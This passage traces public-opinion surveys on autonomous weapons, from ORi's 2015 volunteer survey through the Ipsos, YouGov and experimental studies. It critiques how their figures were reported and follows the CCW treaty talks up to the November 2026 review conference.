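ORi published its results on 9 November 2015, three days before the annual meeting of the CCW parties. The University of British Columbia issued a press release the same day, headlined "Most people want fully autonomous weapons banned". On 11 November, Robohub published an article by ORi titled "Global majority want autonomous weapons banned", though an editor may have chosen that title. Both headlines referred to people in general, although the results came from about a thousand volunteers.

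Moon was more careful when she addressed the delegates on 13 November. The text is in the Open Roboethics initiative's *ORi Statement to the United Nations CCW* (2015). She said that scholars do not agree on what "public conscience" means, and that it would be "inappropriate to equate results of a single public opinion survey" with an accurate measure of it. She added that data from countries where English is not the main language remained scarce. But she argued that states could not follow the dictates of the public conscience without listening to the public. She recommended more international work on public opinion and did not ask for a ban.

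Moon was mainly cautious about inferring public conscience from public opinion. She was less cautious about treating the survey's respondents as the public. In its written report, ORi had concluded that "our survey participants" were reluctant to endorse autonomous weapons, whereas Moon told the delegates that "the public" was. The headlines went further than she did, because they also presented the hypothetical question about a ban as a demand for one, but her statement was closer to them than her warning suggests.

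### What the states decided

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had hoped that the November meeting would create a Group of Governmental Experts, the formal body in which CCW parties usually prepare new rules. In October it had complained at the UN that the talks were "aiming too low and going too slow". According to Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* (2015), at least eleven delegations favoured more formal talks, among them Austria, China, Mexico and the Netherlands. Russia thought this premature because the technology was still "virtual" and had no working models.

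The parties agreed only to a third informal meeting, from 11 to 15 April 2016. Its mandate, reproduced by UNODA, differed from the previous one mainly by allowing the experts to agree on recommendations for the treaty's review conference that December. The Campaign saw this as an improvement but thought the mandate still lacked ambition. Ravinatha Aryasinha, the Sri Lankan ambassador who chaired the parties' meeting, called the change "an important step forward", according to the Sri Lanka Mission (2015). Ninety-four countries attended in April, four more than the year before, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016). The experts did agree on recommendations.

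There is no evidence that ORi's survey influenced any of this. In Reaching Critical Will's detailed account of the November debate, states argued about human control, existing law, national reviews of new weapons and the format of future talks, and none mentioned the survey. Moon could hardly have changed what they said that day, since Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2015) lists her last among the speakers on autonomous weapons, after 23 states.

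When delegates discussed polling in April, they commented on Horowitz's survey, not ORi's. Wareham records that Sierra Leone responded to it and that Russia supported the earlier comments about it, but does not say what either state thought of it. *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (Morley, 2015), a report on the same meeting for the Arms Control Association, does not mention surveys. Cuba, Ecuador, Pakistan and the Holy See were among the states calling for a ban that week, and all four had taken that position before ORi had results.

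Delegates may still have heard about the survey in private or read ORi's report without these records showing it. But the CCW works by consensus, so even if the survey had persuaded most governments, a few objectors could still have blocked a stronger mandate.

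## Later citations, larger polls and the treaty talks, 2017 to 2026

After 2016, other writers cited ORi's survey, usually for one or two percentages. Campaigners soon had much larger polls to rely on, and researchers ran experiments to test how firmly people hold their views. Governments kept discussing autonomous weapons without agreeing to negotiate a treaty.

### How others reported the survey

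Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, used ORi's survey as a small part of its argument that autonomous weapons would violate the Martens Clause. It conceded that polls alone are "not sufficient measures of the public conscience", because the wording of a question can influence the answers and people may answer without moral reflection. It therefore gave more weight to experts who had studied the issue. It also counted the positions of governments, 26 of which supported a ban by July 2018.

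Human Rights Watch misnamed ORi the "Open Robotics Initiative" but correctly reported that 56% of respondents opposed developing and using the weapons. It then wrote that 34% of all respondents rejected them because humans should always make life-and-death decisions. But ORi had asked everyone, including supporters, to choose the main reason for rejecting the weapons. Choosing an objection did not amount to opposition, since about 88% chose one of the five objections and only 56% went on to reject the weapons.

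Galliott and Wyatt cited other figures in a 2020 Australian article, *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reporting that 85% of ORi's respondents opposed offensive use and 67% supported a ban. They left out the condition in the question behind the 67%, as ORi's own summary had. They also called the survey the first to include respondents outside the United States, overlooking the 2007 survey of roboticists and others.

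In *Measurement in AI Policy*, Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020) summarised a talk by Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Their summary comes closest to ORi's wording, stating that 56% thought the weapons "should not be developed or used". But it attributes this view to "global participants", although more than half of the respondents came from five countries. Mishra, Clark and Perrault did not tell readers that ORi's respondents had selected themselves, and neither did Galliott and Wyatt or Human Rights Watch.

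In early 2019, Galliott and Wyatt's research group surveyed more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy about going into combat alongside robots with different degrees of independence. Of these trainees, 51.7% were willing or somewhat willing to do so with a robot that could use force within a predefined area according to preprogrammed decisions. Willingness fell further when the robot was in effect an autonomous weapon. Galliott and Wyatt wrote that a majority would then refuse, but their figures for the three services (50% of the Air Force trainees, 48% of the Army's and 42% of the Navy's) imply that about 47% would. Discomfort with autonomy was therefore common even among people training to command such systems.

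### The Ipsos and YouGov polls

Between 2017 and early 2021 the market research company Ipsos asked the same question in three international polls. It told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that, unlike the drones then in use, could select and attack targets without human intervention. It then asked how they felt about "the use of such lethal autonomous weapons systems in war". Respondents could support or oppose this strongly or somewhat, or say they were unsure.

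Ipsos named no sponsor in its release on the 2017 poll, *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*, although Kosmyna listed the poll among those the Campaign had commissioned. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of...* (2019) and *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) show that the Campaign sponsored the next two polls. The Campaign also commissioned a YouGov poll in ten European countries. According to Human Rights Watch (2019), YouGov asked respondents whether their country should "work towards an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems".

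| Poll | Sponsor | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORi, 2015 | None named | 915 volunteers; 54 countries in the full survey | Development or use | 56% chose neither |
| Ipsos, January 2017 | None named in the release | 11,500 adults, 23 to 25 countries (accounts differ) | Use in war | 56% opposed, 24% not opposed, 19% unsure |
| Ipsos, November to December 2018 | The Campaign | 18,795 adults, 26 countries | Use in war | 61% opposed, 22% in favour, 17% unsure |
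| YouGov, October 2019 | The Campaign | 500 to 1,000 per country, 2,047 in Germany | Own country working towards a ban | 73% yes, 13% no, 14% unsure or no answer |
| Ipsos, November 2020 to January 2021 | The Campaign | 20,505 adults, 28 countries | Use in war | 61% opposed, 21% in favour, 17% no opinion |

For the last poll, Human Rights Watch (2021) gave slightly different figures, with 62% opposed and "nearly 19,000" respondents.

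ORi and Ipsos both found 56% opposed, and *Heed the Call* presented their results as similar, but the Ipsos poll did not replicate ORi's survey. Ipsos asked only about use, while ORi's 56% rejected development as well. Someone who wanted countries to develop the weapons but never use them would have counted as an opponent in the Ipsos poll but not in ORi's 56%. The most comparable ORi figure is the 67% to 74% who ruled out any use. ORi's question also had no "not sure" option. Excluding unsure respondents, 70% were opposed in the 2017 Ipsos poll.

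That figure falls within ORi's range, but the agreement could be a coincidence because the samples were so different. Ipsos also relied on volunteers, the members of its online panels, so it did not claim a conventional margin of error. But unlike ORi, it set a sample size for each country and, in the 2018 and 2020 polls, weighted the answers to match census data.

The Ipsos polls give some support to ORi's finding about people's reasons for opposing the weapons. In 2018, 66% of opponents agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, 54% that they would be unaccountable, and 45% that they would be subject to technical failures. Opponents could choose several reasons, whereas ORi made everyone choose one, so the percentages are not comparable. The moral objection was the most common reason in both surveys, but in seven of the 26 countries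 Ipsos polled, including Argentina, India and Israel, more opponents chose unaccountability.

The YouGov poll measured support for a treaty, but its 73% figure covers only ten European countries, whose governments all already agreed that humans should keep control over the use of force. Stop Killer Robots, as the Campaign now calls itself, acknowledged that the YouGov and Ipsos polls had measured different things, but still compared them and inferred a "clear and growing desire" for action.

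The evidence that opposition grew is mixed. Between 2017 and 2018, support for the weapons fell from 60% to 50% in India, from 47% to 32% in China and from 34% to 24% in the United States, so the rise in overall opposition was not due only to a change in the countries polled. After 2018, overall opposition hardly changed. Stop Killer Robots' *Opposition to killer robots remains strong* reported that opposition had increased in 13 of the 26 countries Ipsos had polled before, including by 16 points in Brazil. It did not mention that opposition had dropped from 74% to 65% in South Korea and from 60% to 53% in China. Ipsos had since raised the upper age limit from 64 to 74, and because older respondents were the most opposed, this may have hidden a small decline in opposition.

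### Differences between countries

National results varied so widely that any "global" percentage is hard to interpret. In 2018 opposition ranged from 78% in Turkey to 37% in India, where 50% were in favour. In Israel, 41% were in favour and 41% were opposed. India was the most favourable country in all three Ipsos polls, and support there had reached 56% by the third.

The 61% for 2018 matches the unweighted average of the 26 national figures, in which Hungary, with about ten million people, counts as much as India, with over 1.3 billion. Weighting the figures by population would reduce opposition to a little over half. That result would still not be a reliable world figure, because most countries were not in the poll and Ipsos warned that its samples in ten countries, including India and China, represented a more affluent and connected part of the population.

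ORi's total is harder still to interpret, because each country's weight depended on how many people responded. The Ipsos results suggest that ORi might have found noticeably less opposition with more Indian and fewer South Korean respondents. They also support ORi's original argument that Americans' views could not represent everyone else's, since 52% of Americans were opposed in 2018, nine points below the average.

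In autumn 2024 Ipsos polled 20,025 adults in 27 countries for Lex International, which funds work on international law. This time it asked about the development as well as the use of autonomous weapons. Ipsos explained in *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024) that its "Global Country Average" did not account for population and was not intended as a world total.

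### Experiments on how firm opinions are

Polls of this kind cannot show what would change people's minds. Horowitz's experiment had suggested that people would oppose autonomous weapons less if the weapons were more useful. Galliott and Wyatt report that opposition in the experiment fell from 48% to 27% when the weapons protected American soldiers and worked better than remotely operated ones. But Horowitz had not asked people to choose between the two types of weapon.

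Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, asked 999 Americans to choose between a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one. In the scenario, a commander in a UN-mandated force fighting the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria planned to strike a suspected training camp in a village. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to one of five versions, which differed in the information given about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents and about who would answer for unlawful deaths.

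When the story did not mention risk, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone. This fits ORi's finding that most people would rather face remotely operated weapons, but the preference is much stronger here, partly because respondents could not say they were indifferent. When the story gave both drones the same risk, the odds of choosing the autonomous one doubled. They rose another tenfold when the remotely controlled drone was modestly more likely to hit civilians. Applied to the 7%, these ratios imply that roughly 13% chose the autonomous drone at equal risk and 60% when it was safer. A larger safety advantage made no significant further difference.

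Many people seem to have assumed that the autonomous drone would make more mistakes. In a separate survey, 300 Americans estimated the risk of misidentification at an average of about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remotely controlled one. Yet people who thought the risks were equal still tended to prefer the remotely controlled drone, so fear of error does not fully explain the preference.

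These results suggest that a person can sincerely choose ORi's most popular objection, "humans should always make life/death decisions", as the main reason for rejecting autonomous weapons and still accept them if they would kill fewer civilians. ORi's survey could not detect this because ORi never asked respondents to weigh the principle against lives. However, more than a third of the respondents in *Algorithmic Aversion?* apparently still preferred the remotely controlled drone when told it was more dangerous to civilians. Some may hold the principle without exceptions, while others may have doubted the figures.

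Accountability affected support for the autonomous drone less than ORi's list of objections might suggest. Telling people that officers would be accountable for unlawful deaths did not significantly increase support. In another survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely to choose that drone.

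*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments with a representative sample of Americans that varied how much of the work a machine did. As the machine's autonomy increased, people blamed the military operator less for mistakes that killed civilians. This gives some support to the worry that responsibility becomes unclear, although people might blame a commander or manufacturer instead. Autonomy had little effect on trust in the system's reliability, which is hard to reconcile with the higher error estimates in *Algorithmic Aversion?*. That study asked people to compare two drones, which may have drawn their attention to differences they would otherwise overlook.

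Most of this research was American, but a later experiment covered the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues report that information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, and that support was highest in China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Millar and Moon had feared that mentioning terrorists would make people approve of almost any weapon. This result counts somewhat against that, but an aggressive state may also provoke anger, and the experiment did not include a question that mentioned no enemy.

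The broadest recent study, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), uses a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries that Ipsos carried out in January 2026. Respondents rated the appropriateness of six military uses of artificial intelligence on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. This last use received the lowest average rating in every country, so respondents distinguished autonomous killing from other military technology. ORi's respondents had similarly distinguished autonomous weapons from remotely operated ones.

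However, the average rating for the autonomous system fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. Most of ORi's respondents had ruled out any use of autonomous weapons, even in defence. The newer survey suggests more tolerance, but an average can be near the middle even when many people strongly object. The question also described a defensive system that destroys "enemy units", and respondents may have been as likely to picture vehicles as people.

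Jungherr and colleagues also measured moral opposition to machines that kill. One of their statements, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, is almost the same as ORi's most popular objection. People who agreed more strongly with such statements gave the autonomous system lower ratings. However, moral opposition predicted those ratings less well than the belief that artificial intelligence benefits society, with associations of −0.17 and 0.74 in a model that compares predictors on a common scale. Moral opposition had almost no association with support for the six uses together, so the objection ORi identified seems to apply specifically to autonomous killing.

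Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support for the six uses. This is compatible with the wide range in the Ipsos polls, because the nine countries did not include India, Israel or Turkey, and even large differences between national averages can be small compared with the disagreements among people within each country.

### The treaty talks

The CCW parties created a Group of Governmental Experts in December 2016, and formal talks began in 2017. Campaigners used the Ipsos polls to try to speed up the talks. Amnesty International cited the 2018 poll in criticising the states that had blocked progress that November, and Human Rights Watch (2019) also publicised it. Both wrote that 61% opposed the development of the weapons, although Ipsos had asked about their use. When the parties failed to agree in November 2020 on a programme for the following year,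 the Campaign again responded with a poll. Mary Wareham, its coordinator, said that public concerns were "telling political leaders to act now".

Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, so no single state can block a resolution. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A year later it adopted a second resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, which led to consultations in New York in May 2025. These votes showed wide support for action, but General Assembly resolutions do not bind states as a treaty would.

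The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called for a binding treaty by 2026, the year the CCW talks were due to reach a decision. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) records further discussions in Geneva in the two months before late October. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) previewed the review conference of 16 to 20 November, where states were to consider what might become the basis of a treaty. By then the convention had 128 parties, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

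The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia held up the agenda on the opening day and, on the morning of Saturday 21 November, after the planned end, refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The parties settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, gives 2028 as the date for completing this work and adds that over 100 countries had wanted a binding agreement, which Russia, the United States and Israel opposed.

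In the last Ipsos poll, most respondents in those three countries had opposed autonomous weapons (58% in Russia, 55% in the United States and 53% in Israel), but their governments evidently did not treat such results as a reason to accept a treaty. The campaigners whose first reactions Løvold quotes did not rely on polls either. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of artificial intelligence, complained that the consensus rule had overridden "the voices of the majority", apparently meaning the majority of states. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, argued that armies were already using autonomous weapons technology and that delay put civilians at risk.
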